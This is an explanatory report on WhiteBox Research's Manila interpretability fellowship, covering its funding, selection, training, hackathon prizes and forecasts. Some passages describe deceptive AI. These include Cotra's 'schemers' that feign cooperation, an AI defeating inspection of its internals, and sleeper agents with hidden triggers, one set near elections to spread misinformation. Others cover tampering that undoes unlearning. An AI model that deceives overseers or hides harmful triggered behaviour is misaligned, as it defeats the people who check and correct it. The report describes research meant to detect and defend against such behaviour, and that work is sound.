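# WhiteBox Research's AI interpretability fellowship in Manila: design, results and costs

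## The 2023 proposal to train interpretability researchers in Manila

WhiteBox Research was a small nonprofit in Manila that trained people to do mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Clark Urzo, Brian Tan and Kriz Tahimic founded it in August 2023, and its first cohort ran from February to August 2024. The founders sought money to pilot a course for 10 to 15 people in a mid-2023 proposal on Manifund, a website where projects publicly ask for charitable funding. Their longer-term aim was "a thriving alignment hub in Southeast Asia" to complement London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

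### Interpretability, hubs and funders

A neural network consists of very large tables of numbers, which training adjusts until the network performs well. Nobody writes the rules it follows, so its developers can see that it works without knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how it works by studying its internal parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) adds that this understanding should serve concrete scientific and engineering goals. The findings can be very small. For example, one team at Alignment Jam (2023), a weekend research contest, reported that a single neuron in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, encodes the word "an".

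The hope is that interpretability research will help with safety, since a model's behaviour alone may not reveal its aims. In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), the researcher Neel Nanda argued that a sufficiently capable model that does a task well to deceive people would look essentially the same as one that does it well to help them. To tell them apart, someone has to look at how the model does the task.

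AI safety researchers cluster in London and the Bay Area, especially Berkeley, and so do the mentors and employers whom newcomers need to meet. WhiteBox did field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of a field's researchers, and its founders used programmes in those hubs as reference points. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) gives fellows a mentor for 12 weeks of research in Berkeley or London. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, so a place there is a fair sign that someone is on the way to a research job. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) teaches machine-learning skills to people at an earlier stage. Its six-week run in May and June 2023 covered interpretability, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and training at scale.

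Apart Research works remotely. Its weekend hackathons, called Alignment Jam in 2023, let people anywhere try a short research project, and the most promising go on to longer programmes. One of these was a research fellowship called Apart Lab around 2024.

WhiteBox paid for its first cohort with money from Manifund donors and the Long-Term Future Fund. Manifund, the charitable arm of the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, opened a regranting programme in 2023, in which donors give budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who choose what to fund and publish their reasons. The first 14 regrantors had between $50,000 and $400,000 each. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of EA Funds, has a team of fund managers. It focused on small and medium-sized projects, with grants under $300,000 (EA Funds, 2023). *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that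 the fund accepted 19.3% of applications over those eleven months. Both funders grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

### Why one narrow subject

BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals and EffiSciences' ML4Good, two programmes for people early in their careers, covered many alignment topics. WhiteBox's founders, Urzo, Tan and Tahimic, thought that having a whole group study one area in depth was an underexplored strategy. The only interpretability example they knew of was REMIX, a programme at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They hoped that a narrow focus would give them an edge over larger programmes in both quality and cost, but they had no results to support this. The fact that few people had tried it was about equally consistent with a missed opportunity and a mediocre idea.

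They chose interpretability for its "tight feedback loops", which Nanda's introduction to the field helps explain. A beginner can take a small model, or one that somebody else trained, guess what a component does, delete it, and run the model again to see what breaks. The results are sometimes surprising. In GPT-2 Small, deleting one important attention head (a component that moves information between words) causes a later head to take over its function, so the first head looks less important than it was. A learner can discover this by experiment, without waiting for an expert's verdict, which appeals to a group with few experts. But Nanda did not think this removed the need for experts, and he warned newcomers that learning to do research well is particularly hard without a mentor.

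Nanda's 200 problems were to serve as both exercise and exam. They carry grades from A to D:

- A: a good beginner's problem, which might take a few days to two weeks after some preparation.
- B: open to beginners, but likely to take at least several weeks.
- C: harder or vaguer, and possibly a two- to three-month intern project.
- D: ambitious, and only a rough idea that someone would first have to turn into a project.

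The founders conceded that the problems were not necessarily of the utmost importance to interpretability. They liked that hardly anyone was working on them, as a public sign-up spreadsheet showed, so a solution would be new work that others could build on. The plan's weak point is that it did not specify a grade of problem, so "one open problem" could mean two weeks' work or a few months'. In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the list saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on, partly because it left out sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for extracting readable features from a network.

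### Why Manila

The founders cited low living costs, an English-speaking population and lax visa requirements as reasons to choose Manila. A furnished one-bedroom flat there rented for $250 to $400 a month, so researchers could work for far longer on the same grant, and people who could not afford London or Berkeley might come.

That argument mixes two projects, attracting foreign researchers and training local ones. Cheap rent and easy visas are reasons for a foreign researcher to move to Manila, but they matter much less to a Filipino student who already lives there, and the pilot was for people like that. The case for training locals rests on untapped talent, which WhiteBox Research mostly took for granted in 2023. A year later, it made this case explicitly in a second funding request, arguing that Southeast Asia has about 700 million people and barely any other AI safety training programmes.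 The founders could also recruit from EA Philippines, the national effective altruism group, where Tan counted at least 12 people with a strong interest in AI risk.

### The team and its milestones

Urzo, a part-time independent alignment researcher, was to lead the training. Urzo had attended MATS workshops remotely in the winter of 2022, helped teach an introductory safety course, and in 2015 co-founded one of the first virtual reality companies in the Philippines. Tan, who would handle operations and marketing, had co-founded EA Philippines in 2018 and supported local groups as a contractor for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Tahimic was a fourth-year computer science student writing a thesis on superposition, in which networks represent more features in a layer than it has dimensions. Nobody on the team had published interpretability research. Tahimic had just finished the prerequisites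 section of Nanda's beginner's guide, and Tan was starting on it. Callum McDougall, ARENA's co-founder, had agreed to advise them.

They asked for $73,460 to pay for nine months at 1.9 full-time equivalents, split 0.8 for Urzo, 0.7 for Tan and 0.4 for Tahimic, plus running costs. The least they could work with was $34,700 for six months. Roughly 70% of their time would go on finding and training people and 20% on their own studies. Within the nine months they planned to:

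- train 10 to 15 participants over eight weeks, in or near a top university in Metro Manila;
- have the cohort take at least third place in an Alignment Jam interpretability hackathon or, if the Jam did not keep to its schedule, in an equally credible competition, "possibly organized by us";
- publish 3 to 5 high-quality posts on a joint research blog, with endorsement from other researchers in the field as the test;
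- write up a decisive solution to at least one of Nanda's open problems, with more to follow regularly after the programme;
- produce at least three people, not counting themselves, who could do serious interpretability research, for example by becoming MATS fellows in 2024 or by reaching "a certain bar of research quality".

The course was to use a flipped classroom, in which students read the material before class and do exercises in class. It would also use mastery learning, in which students move on only once they know a topic well.

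Some of these targets were much firmer than others. Third place in an Alignment Jam was a modest target. The January 2023 contest drew 15 submissions from teams that had 48 hours to work, and after entrants rated one another's projects, judges picked four winners. Another interpretability contest in the series, Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon*, drew 25 entries. But outsiders would decide who placed, as they would decide who got into MATS. The "certain bar" was undefined, so the founders could judge for themselves whether they had met the most important of the five goals.

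The proposal included a premortem, a list of ways the project might fail. Too few talented people might join, or five or fewer might finish. To reduce these risks, the founders planned to recruit from already selective pools, such as mathematics olympiad participants and the country's top science schools, and to filter for motivation first and ability second. The training might also be too weak to produce good research, so Urzo and Tahimic would first try to place in a hackathon themselves.

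### Objections and replies on Manifund

The first substantial comment, which its writer called a very quick note, came from Gaurav Yadav, a community builder who knew Tan from online effective altruism groups. Yadav expected the team to carry out its plans if it got the money, but could not commit any funding and had doubts about the plans. One doubt was about the idea of a new hub, since people keen on alignment might gain more from visiting Berkeley. In a reply written mostly by Urzo, the team agreed that Berkeley was valuable for those with the means to go, but said many potential researchers in Southeast Asia would find it costly or hard to get there.

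There is later evidence on both sides. In a survey, the 26 people who completed ARENA's 2026 course in London rated the value of being in its shared AI safety office at 9.4 out of 10, and many said they learnt most about the field over meals there. This supports Yadav, although everyone surveyed had managed to get to London. MATS now offers a $19,200 stipend, free housing, and travel and visa costs where needed. Money is therefore less of a barrier for anyone who can win a place, but it remains one for the people a training course is meant for, who are not yet good enough to win one.

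Yadav also doubted that research sprints suited open problems, because people tend not to learn well in a rush, but was only 45% confident in this. Urzo said the team wanted fast exploration rather than fast paper-writing, which meant splitting an open question into two dozen smaller ones, each doable in one sitting, and hitting the mistakes and dead ends early. This is a sensible way to practise, but it leaves open who would notice if a novice split the question badly.

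Yadav worried about mentorship because only one member of the team seemed to have formal experience in interpretability, and one person would struggle to guide 10 to 15 trainees. The founders were confident about the training phase, since they would prepare the materials once and Urzo had taught classes of more than 40. They admitted that they needed help with the research phase. Urzo and Tahimic would advise the students while taking advice from a more senior researcher, and they had emailed Nanda and another interpretability researcher, Joseph Bloom. Experience teaching a large class is little evidence that someone can judge which research directions are promising, so the founders' answer to Yadav depended on an adviser they had not yet found.

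One objection, to the proposal's phrase "highly neglected", got no answer. Yadav was 60% sure that interpretability was already slightly saturated, but had partly misread the phrase, which referred to Nanda's listed problems and not to the field. Yadav did have a point about the field. Zhang and colleagues record that the Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for interpretability grants in this period because hiring and funding elsewhere had made the area less neglected. They called the change mild to moderate, and the fund approved a grant to WhiteBox in November 2023.

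Renan Araujo read this exchange, held a call with the whole team and gave $12,000. Manifund's *What we're funding (week 1)* had described him as a new regrantor who incubated projects at the research organisation Rethink Priorities and had a strong network across Southeast Asia and India. Tan's donation record lists four smaller gifts totalling $420. These donations came to a little over a third of the team's minimum, and Araujo urged others to give at least $23,000 more.

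Araujo's public note contained more doubts than praise. Araujo expected mentorship to be the main challenge, because the founders were junior, had never run such a programme and had not heard back from Nanda, among others. Araujo also thought they might not be able to run a whole organisation. Against these doubts, Araujo cited Tan's evident competence (Araujo knew the other two less well) and the fact that no other group seemed to be filling the gap. Araujo also reasoned that if the three founders learnt by doing, they could gain the experience to guide the next group.

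Another worry was that graduates might use their interpretability skills, which are useful for both safety and capabilities work, to make AI systems more powerful without making them safer. Araujo thought the extra harm would be small because AI was already so mainstream. In their premortem, the founders had planned to argue openly for safety, refuse support to anyone seeking a non-safety role at a top AI lab, and expel people who repeatedly broke rules on sharing dangerous information. These measures would not stop a graduate who changed their mind a year later, so Araujo's argument that the extra harm would be small is probably the better defence.

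Araujo was also unsure whether the team would find enough talented people, and suspected that the same money might do more around the existing hubs. *Running the Bogotá hub* (2026), a later account by an organiser in Colombia, is mildly reassuring about talent. It reports that 179 people applied to a local hackathon site and that the scarce resource was organisers' time. However, a weekend event takes far less commitment than months of research.

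Araujo argued that funders had experimented too little outside the hubs to know whether training in Manila would be more cost-effective, and that many able people cannot move to a hub, for instance because of visas. Even if training near a hub is more cost-effective on average, a small trial elsewhere can be worth funding when a good result would redirect much larger sums later. This holds only if funders can compare the trial's results with those of a hub programme. Hackathon placings and MATS fellowships would allow that comparison, because people trained in London and Berkeley compete for them too.

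## How the first cohort was selected and trained, late 2023 to May 2024

The Long-Term Future Fund's grant and Araujo's regrant gave the founders enough money to last until about August 2024. They turned the pilot into a five-month, part-time programme, the WhiteBox AI Interpretability Fellowship. It began with a training phase called the Trials, and those who passed went on to the Proving Ground, three months of guided research.

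### Choosing 13 fellows

WhiteBox Research spent about a month on publicity. At the start of 2024 it held an online discussion, "Career Planning in the Age of AI", which drew about 27 people, including four whom it later accepted. Fifty-three people applied and WhiteBox accepted 13, slightly above the targets of 50 and 12.

The first of three stages combined essays with Bongard problems, puzzles named after the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard. Each problem shows six drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to find the rule that separates them. In an easy example, every drawing on the left is a triangle and every drawing on the right has four sides, while differences in size, position and shading are irrelevant. The problems require no mathematics or programming, so they suit a search for ability among inexperienced people. Solving them also resembles a routine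 interpretability task, in which a researcher reads the texts that make a neuron most active and guesses what they have in common.

The essay questions covered two alignment texts. In the first, Ajeya Cotra compares three kinds of AI model: "saints" that sincerely try to help, "sycophants" that only seek approval, and "schemers" that pretend to cooperate while pursuing other aims. In the second, Lee Sharkey, who later became an adviser to WhiteBox, considers how a capable AI might defeat attempts to read its internals.

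In the second stage, applicants solved coding problems that were tricky even with help from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The third stage was an unstructured interview, modelled largely on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast *Conversations with Tyler*. This format may bring out curiosity that a test misses, but candidates who face different questions are hard to compare, and interviewers can easily favour people they enjoy talking to.

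The 13 fellows were aged 18 to 26, with an average age of 21. They included a silver medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a 19-year-old who had just raised seed funding for a startup, and a fluent speaker of Lojban, an artificial language based on formal logic. Some rejected applicants knew more machine learning than the fellows did, so WhiteBox deliberately chose potential over experience.

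The team acknowledged in March 2024 that less experienced fellows would probably need more of the prerequisites than ARENA's students did, and might not get far into interpretability until the research phase in June. This somewhat undercut the founders' original hope of gaining an edge from intensive training in one narrow subject, because beginners first have to learn a good deal of general machine learning, which a general course could teach equally well.

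### The Trials

The Trials ran for eleven weeks, from 24 February to 11 May 2024, though WhiteBox Research called this two months. The 2023 proposal had planned for eight weeks. Fellows committed 10 to 15 hours a week, or roughly 110 to 165 hours in total, which is three to four weeks of full-time work. They spent most of this time in eight-hour, in-person sessions on Saturdays. They also had a two-night welcoming retreat.

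The team kept the flipped classroom and mastery learning from its proposal, but the timetable made both harder. Fellows had to do the reading before class, and the eight-hour Saturday session left only two to seven hours for it in the rest of the week. Mastery learning gives slower students more time, but all the fellows shared one weekly session and one end date.

Mastery learning also requires frequent checks on what each student knows. Fellows viewed and submitted exercises and got feedback through GitHub Classroom and nbgrader, two tools common in university computing courses. GitHub Classroom gives each student a private copy of an assignment and collects the finished work. Teachers can use nbgrader to run tests automatically on the code in a student's notebook and to add comments by hand. Some of the work was still manual in July, when the team was planning to automate the checking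 of exercises so that the next cohort would get faster feedback.

Kyle Reynoso, a computer science graduate who worked as a machine-learning engineer for an Australian startup, joined as a part-time teaching assistant in February. Tahimic, who was supposed to share the curriculum and teaching with Urzo, left for health reasons in the spring, during the first course, and Reynoso took on more work. Even before Tahimic left, Yadav had thought the team had too little interpretability experience.

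### "We has an neuron"

Near the end of the Trials, the fellows formed groups for a two-day internal hackathon. They learned to use TransformerLens, a software library for reading and editing a language model's internal activity, and tried some interpretability research. The winning group repeated a known experiment on how GPT-2 predicts the word "an", then applied the same methods to "has" and "have". They called their report "We has an neuron".

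The title is a joke about the original, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (Joseph Miller and Clement Neo, 2023), which examines how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The correct choice depends on the next word, but GPT-2 writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so it has to choose before it has written that word.

They first needed a prompt that would make the model predict "an" as the next word, which was surprisingly hard to find. They gave up on GPT-2 Small and switched to GPT-2 Large. The prompt that worked opened with "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear" and continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave "an" a 64% probability. Without the opening sentence, it predicted other words, such as "up".

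GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, each of which adds its output to a running total. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Miller and Neo calculated the scores for "an" and "a" after each layer, as if the model had stopped there. The gap between the two scores moved sharply in favour of "an" after the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a block of neurons) in layer 31.

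To test what was responsible, they used activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the apple prompt and save the activity of every component.
2. Run the same prompt with "lemon" in place of "apple", so that the model now favours "a".
3. Run the lemon prompt again, but overwrite one component's activity with the value saved from the apple run, and measure how far the model moves back towards "an".

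Let D be the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a". The measure is the share of the difference in D between apple and lemon that a patch recovers: (D after the patch − D for lemon) ÷ (D for apple − D for lemon). In an invented example, if D is +2 for apple, −2 for lemon and 0 after the patch, the patch has recovered 2 out of 4, or 50%.

Patching the whole MLP in layer 31 recovered 49% of the effect. Neurons within an MLP do not feed into one another, so Miller and Neo could patch them one at a time, and neuron 892 alone recovered 50%. The layer's other neurons made no net contribution. About half of the effect came from elsewhere in the model, and they could only guess where.

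Miller and Neo pointed out in the comments on their post that patching shows only that the neuron matters for this particular prompt. They therefore ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest levels it always was. They also found that the neuron's output weights, which determine what it adds to the running total, closely matched the vector that represents "an" (the two had a large dot product), so the neuron directly raises the score of "an" whenever it is active.

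Nanda, who judged the hackathon that produced this work, found the patching results most convincing and the rest weaker and "not very principled". *Identifying semantic neurons, mechanistic circuits* (2023), a write-up of the contest, reproduces his comments. He wanted to see the finding replicated on other models. He also objected to the team's summary that the neuron encoded "an", because this sounds as if the neuron responds to the word. The neuron actually activates just before "an" and predicts it, which he thought was much more interesting.

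To study "has" and "have", the fellows needed different pairs of prompts, with a singular and a plural subject, such as "the cat" and "the cats", replacing the apple and the lemon. The search for the responsible component can then proceed as before. But the correct verb usually depends on a subject already in the text, even if other words intervene, as in "the keys to the cabinet have", whereas "an" depends on a word still to come. Even if a single neuron in the last few layers favoured "has", the steps leading to it would probably be different.

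WhiteBox Research describes the project in two sentences, without figures, and does not say which structures the group found for "has" and "have". Still, beginners repeated a published experiment and adapted it in two days, about the time that Miller and Neo had for their original hackathon entry. The project was a sensible size for people who had just started using the software. It was also much easier than the original, because Miller and Neo had already chosen the question, found a method that worked and published their code. The project is therefore little evidence of whether the fellows could choose a good question themselves.

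Clement Neo, one of the original authors, soon became one of three external mentors for the Proving Ground, with Maheep Chaudhary and Jonathan Ng.

Neo had also been working on what activates this kind of neuron, a question the 2023 post left mostly open. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) traced the inputs of neurons that predict particular words back to attention heads. For a neuron that predicts "as", they found a head that was active in phrases such as "as early as" but not in "such as". They had GPT-4 describe when each head would be active, then tested whether it could predict the head's activity on new text from the description alone. The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, so clear examples like the "as" head were exceptions.

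There is now a better answer to the original puzzle of how a model can choose "an" before it has written the next word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3, a family of openly available models, with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". They broke the models' activity into features, each ideally standing for one concept. Features for "accountant" were already active before the model wrote the article. Deleting them made the model worse at choosing "an", and boosting them fivefold often corrected its mistakes. These features worked largely through other features that promote "a" or "an", and neuron 892 may do a similar job in GPT-2.

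Model size made a large difference. The two smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a", and of the five sizes whose features were studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably got "an" right. GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters, also rarely predicted "an". The word occurred 12,000 times in Miller and Neo's sample of text but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times.

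Hanna and Ameisen also tested verbs, using a design that could have let the fellows keep the original puzzle. In the prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the choice between "is" and "are" depends on a number the model hasn't written yet. The models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could often do the subtraction but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

### The fellows' verdict on the Trials

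Ten of the 13 fellows answered a survey about the Trials. WhiteBox Research reports that their average likelihood of recommending the course was 9.5 out of 10, with a net promoter score of +89. This score, which companies use to measure customer loyalty, is the percentage of respondents who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6, so it can range from −100 to +100.

The average rating of 9.5 and the net promoter score of +89 are not quite consistent. Ten answers would give a score that is a multiple of ten, such as +80 or +90. With 13 or fewer answers, +89 is possible only if there were nine, eight from promoters and one from a passive (8 ÷ 9 is 88.9%). But nine whole-number ratings cannot average 9.5, because they would have to add up to 85.5, while ten can. Perhaps the team left somebody out of one calculation or allowed half points. The discrepancy is trivial either way,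 and the fellows who answered clearly liked the course.

The missing answers matter more, because if the three fellows who did not respond had given the course 5 out of 10, the average would have fallen to about 8.5. Three of the original 13 fellows were absent from the Proving Ground. If these were the three who did not respond, the survey covers only those who stayed.

Even a complete survey of this kind would measure satisfaction, not learning. People can enjoy a free course with good company and a retreat without getting much better at research. They may also give generous ratings because they know the organisers personally and are about to get their help finding mentors. Exercise scores from before and after each topic would be more direct evidence of learning.

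MATS used harder tests in the same period, although its participants were far more experienced. In its winter 2023–24 programme, mentors assessed 56 scholars and judged that 77% could produce a first-author paper at a top conference. Mentors may rate their own students too generously, but they are able to judge the work. Alumni also graded the scholars' research plans. About five months after the programme's four-month extension ended in July 2024, MATS found that 75% of scholars had published results in some form.

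In the WhiteBox survey, the average fellow was also "neutral" about becoming an AI interpretability or safety researcher before the Trials and "interested" afterwards, meaning that it was among their top three career plans. The neutral starting point is a little surprising, because the founders had intended to select for motivation first and ability second. Either they meant general drive, or the puzzles and coding problems influenced selection more than the essays did. Ten fellows' decision to continue suggests that the course changed some minds, since the Proving Ground, which they began on 1 June, meant another three months at 10 to 15 hours a week.

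## The first cohort's research and its results against the team's goals

The Proving Ground ran from 1 June to 31 August 2024 and kept the eight-hour Saturday sessions. At 10 to 15 hours a week, each of the ten fellows had 130 to 195 hours for research, or three to five weeks of full-time work. That was enough for one of Nanda's A problems and perhaps a B problem, but probably not for a C problem, which he thought could take an intern two to three months.

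Yadav and Araujo had worried that WhiteBox lacked mentors. Chaudhary, Neo and Ng partly filled that gap, and the team planned to match most fellows with one of them. Tan had asked each mentor to meet one or two fellows online for about 45 minutes a week, or just under ten hours over the summer. A weekly meeting can stop a beginner from pursuing a hopeless idea for long, but it doesn't help much if they get stuck the day after. Between meetings, fellows could turn to one another or to Urzo and Reynoso, who were still studying interpretability so that they could guide people better.

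### The fellows' projects

Six fellows worked alone, each on a problem from Nanda's list. WhiteBox Research's 2023 proposal, *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila*, set substantial progress on that list as an explicit aim. By spring 2024, Tan described the problems more modestly as "excellent forcing functions" for learning the fundamentals and did not expect the fellows to produce immediately useful research, which is sensible for a first project. The team still used the list as its main early sign of whether fellows could contribute to the field later, although it did not publish which six problems the fellows chose or how hard they were.

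Two more fellows worked together on sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, makes them do something harmful. Apart Research's *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* (2024) describes another team's project on sleeper agents that activate near elections and spread misinformation. Ordinary testing can easily miss such a model because the testers may never try the trigger, so sleeper agents are a good case for examining a model's internals.

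The pair's tool was the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to re-describe a model's internal activity. Let x be the list of numbers that represents the activity at one point in the model. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then uses f to rebuild an approximation of x, written x̂. In the standard version, training minimises

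‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the entries of f).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers hope that each entry of f will then represent one recognisable concept, which single neurons often do not.

A researcher can run a sleeper agent on text with and without the trigger, look for features that are active only when the trigger is present, and delete those features to see whether the bad behaviour stops. This comparison requires knowing the trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, cites a newer tool that may help, the sparse crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers published in 2024. A crosscoder can learn a shared set of features for two models, so a researcher with a clean copy of the suspect model can look for features that only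 one of them has. WhiteBox Research says the pair wanted to interpret and mitigate sleeper agents, but gives no method or result.

The last two fellows were interns on Apart Research's Catastrophic Cybersecurity Evals Project. An evaluation, or eval, is a set of tasks that measures what a model can or will do, in this case hacking that could cause very serious damage. Evals normally test a model's behaviour without examining its internals, so this work departed from the fellowship's subject. In the spring Tan had said that fellows could work on other projects if they practised the fundamentals of interpretability and could realistically finish by the end of August. A cybersecurity eval does not seem to meet the first condition. But Tan had also argued that promising researchers often have strong views about what to work on and are more motivated when they can follow them. An internship at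 an established organisation is also good for a beginner.

By July the team was considering training some fellows in evals the following year because demand for that work was high. Adapting to demand is reasonable, but it weakens the founders' original claim that a narrow focus was an advantage.

### Two hackathon placings in May

The cohort's clearest successes came before the Proving Ground started. Teams that included fellows won prizes at two Apart Research hackathons in May 2024. The first was a week before the Trials ended, and the second was two weeks after.

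Four fellows, advised by Reynoso, came third in the AI Security Evaluation Hackathon on 25–27 May and won $300. Their entry, "Say No to Mass Destruction: Benchmarking Refusals to Answer Dangerous Questions", tested whether models refuse to answer such questions. WhiteBox Research does not report which models they tested or how often those models refused. Such tests often give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything, so a good benchmark also needs harmless questions that look dangerous. It is unclear whether the fellows included any.

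"Beyond Refusal: Scrubbing Hazards from Open-Source Models" did better, winning first place and $1,000 at the AI and Democracy Hackathon on 3–6 May. It examined how to keep dangerous knowledge out of the wrong hands when anyone can download and alter a model. A model trained to refuse certain questions still has the knowledge. Developers can instead use unlearning, which trains the model to forget the hazardous material while keeping the rest of what it knows. The team asked whether unlearning would hold up against someone who tampered with the model's internals to undo its safety training. They used models that had undergone unlearning based on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a public set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. The contest had opened with a talk on that benchmark.

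The team thought these models were potentially more robust. Simon Lermen, one of the judges, said the results "seem to support" the claim about unlearning, but found the wording about fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) unclear in places. Another judge, Nina Rimsky, liked the idea of putting unlearning under more adversarial pressure and suggested similar experiments on other unlearning techniques. However, a failed attack in a three-day contest is weak evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker with months to work.

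The team faced a respectable field. *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* reports 153 sign-ups, about 60 people who submitted work and 23 final entries, four of which won prizes. But this was only partly a result for the fellowship, because only one of the team's three members, Ivan Enclonar, was a fellow. The others were Reynoso, a professional machine-learning engineer who worked for WhiteBox, and Lexley Villasis. Nobody outside the team can tell how much of the work Enclonar did. The third place is better evidence about the training because all four entrants were fellows, although Reynoso advised them.

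In 2023, the founders set a target of at least third place in an interpretability hackathon or an equally credible competition. They met it on a reasonable reading, and outside judges decided the results. However, the all-fellow team won its prize for an eval, and Reynoso's team won in an AI governance contest with a project that WhiteBox Research calls "interpretability-related". The prizes show that some fellows could produce decent safety research quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that the fellows had learned to reverse-engineer a network.

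Apart Research then invited all five fellows who had placed to join Apart Lab, its longer research programme. Since it invited all of them, the invitations probably followed from the prizes and shouldn't count as independent evidence of the fellows' ability.

### The team's forecasts

In mid-2024, while the Proving Ground was under way, the three team members published goals for the rest of the year with a probability for each. Each probability was the average of their individual forecasts (linear opinion pooling with equal weights). Averaging helps most when forecasters know different things, but these three ran the same small programme, so they shared most of their information and probably their hopes for it.

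They also set a further goal of each kind for January to May 2025, which fellows from either cohort could help meet. They estimated the probability of meeting each one assuming they had already met the corresponding 2024 goal, so the chance of meeting both is the product of the two probabilities. For the open problems, this is 0.54 × 0.55, or about 30%.

| Goal for 2024 | Forecast | Further goal for January–May 2025 | Forecast if the 2024 goal is met | Chance of both |
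|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve or make substantial progress on four open problems by the end of September | 54% | Eight more problems | 55% | 30% |
| Get one fellow into a safety research fellowship, role or grant that is at least half-time | 75% | Two more fellows | 65% | 49% |
| Have four fellows spending 10 hours a week on alignment study or interpretability projects | 79% | Four more fellows | 89% | 70% |

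These products are approximate, because multiplying two averages is not quite the same as averaging each person's product. They still usefully correct the impression given by the separate figures, which are all above 50%. The team thought it more likely than not that it would fall short on open problems at some point before June 2025, and gave itself about even odds on placements.

If the three 2024 goals were independent, the probabilities in the table would give a 32% chance of meeting all of them (0.54 × 0.75 × 0.79). They probably were not independent, because a strong fellow could count towards all three, so the true chance was likely higher. It could not exceed 54%, the probability of the least likely goal.

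Only six fellows were working on open problems, so the team needed four of them to succeed unless somebody solved two. If each had an independent 60% chance, the probability of at least four successes would be 54%, the same as the team's forecast. A 60% chance seems optimistic for beginners working alone and part-time. But the standard was not very high, since the team defined substantial progress as work at least as rigorous as the "an" neuron post. Nanda had found parts of that post unconvincing, and its authors had done the original version in a weekend.

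The definition was still an improvement on the "certain bar of research quality" in the 2023 proposal, because anyone can read the post and compare the fellows' work with it. Neo co-wrote the post, so he was well placed to make that comparison, although he was also mentoring the fellows.

The team's placement goal became easier over time. In 2023 the founders wanted at least three people who could do serious interpretability research, for instance as MATS fellows. In spring 2024 they wanted one fellow to get into a full-time safety research fellowship such as MATS. By that summer, any research fellowship, job or grant that took up at least half of a working week counted, including Apart Lab and SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs beginners with research mentors. The fellow did not have to publish anything.

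The team acknowledged that some fellowships are more valuable and harder to enter than others. It said it would ideally get somebody into one like MATS, but that this might be difficult. It was probably right to adjust the goal, because people who had started interpretability in February were unlikely to win a MATS place for the following winter. But a funder who saw only "one fellow placed" could easily overestimate the achievement.

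The team first gave the easier goal a 52% chance. It raised this to 75% in July, after Apart Research invited the five fellows to join Apart Lab, probably in October or November. The team expected at least one of them to work there half-time or more. If the five decided independently, each would need only about a 24% chance of doing so for the overall probability to be 75%. The increase therefore looks justified, but it depended on places at a single organisation, which the fellows had earned through prizes they had already won.

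The goal also required the placement to be counterfactual, meaning that the fellow would not have got it without WhiteBox. This is a good condition but very hard to check. The cohort included an olympiad medallist and others who might have entered AI safety anyway. But the average fellow had been neutral about a career in the field in February, and the five invitations came from contests that fellows entered with help from WhiteBox staff.

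**Continued work.** The third goal was the easiest, as the forecast reflects. Fellows could count even if they were studying without pay or a supervisor, and the fellowship had already required at least 10 hours a week. The goal measures whether people stay interested after the Saturday sessions stop, which is useful to know about 21-year-olds with many other options. The 2025 version had a loophole, because the team planned to run its second cohort until about March, and those fellows would spend at least 10 hours a week on interpretability just by attending. Unless the team excluded those hours, running the programme would almost be enough to meet the goal, which may help explain the 89% forecast.

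All of these forecasts assumed full funding for the second cohort. In September 2024 the team secured enough for the smaller of its two proposed budgets, so on a strict reading the condition may not have been met. This matters little for the open problems, which were due that same month, and more for the 2025 goals.

### What the team achieved

Two weeks before the Proving Ground ended, Tan wrote that the team hoped to share more good outcomes over the following months. Tan's later final reports on Manifund only account for the spending and link to a retrospective on the cohort. They do not give the outcome of any of the three forecast goals.

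| Goal | Outcome on the Manifund record |
|---|---|
| At least third place in a credible hackathon (2023) | Met, but not in an interpretability contest |
| At least three people able to do serious interpretability research (2023) | Unreported |
| Four open problems by the end of September 2024 | Unreported |
| One counterfactual placement, at least half-time, by the end of 2024 | Unreported; five fellows had invitations to Apart Lab |
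| Four fellows still working 10 hours a week at the end of 2024 | Unreported |
| At least seven fellows finishing the Proving Ground | Unreported; ten started |
| An average recommendation score of at least 8.5 out of 10 | 9.5 for the Trials; unreported for the whole fellowship |

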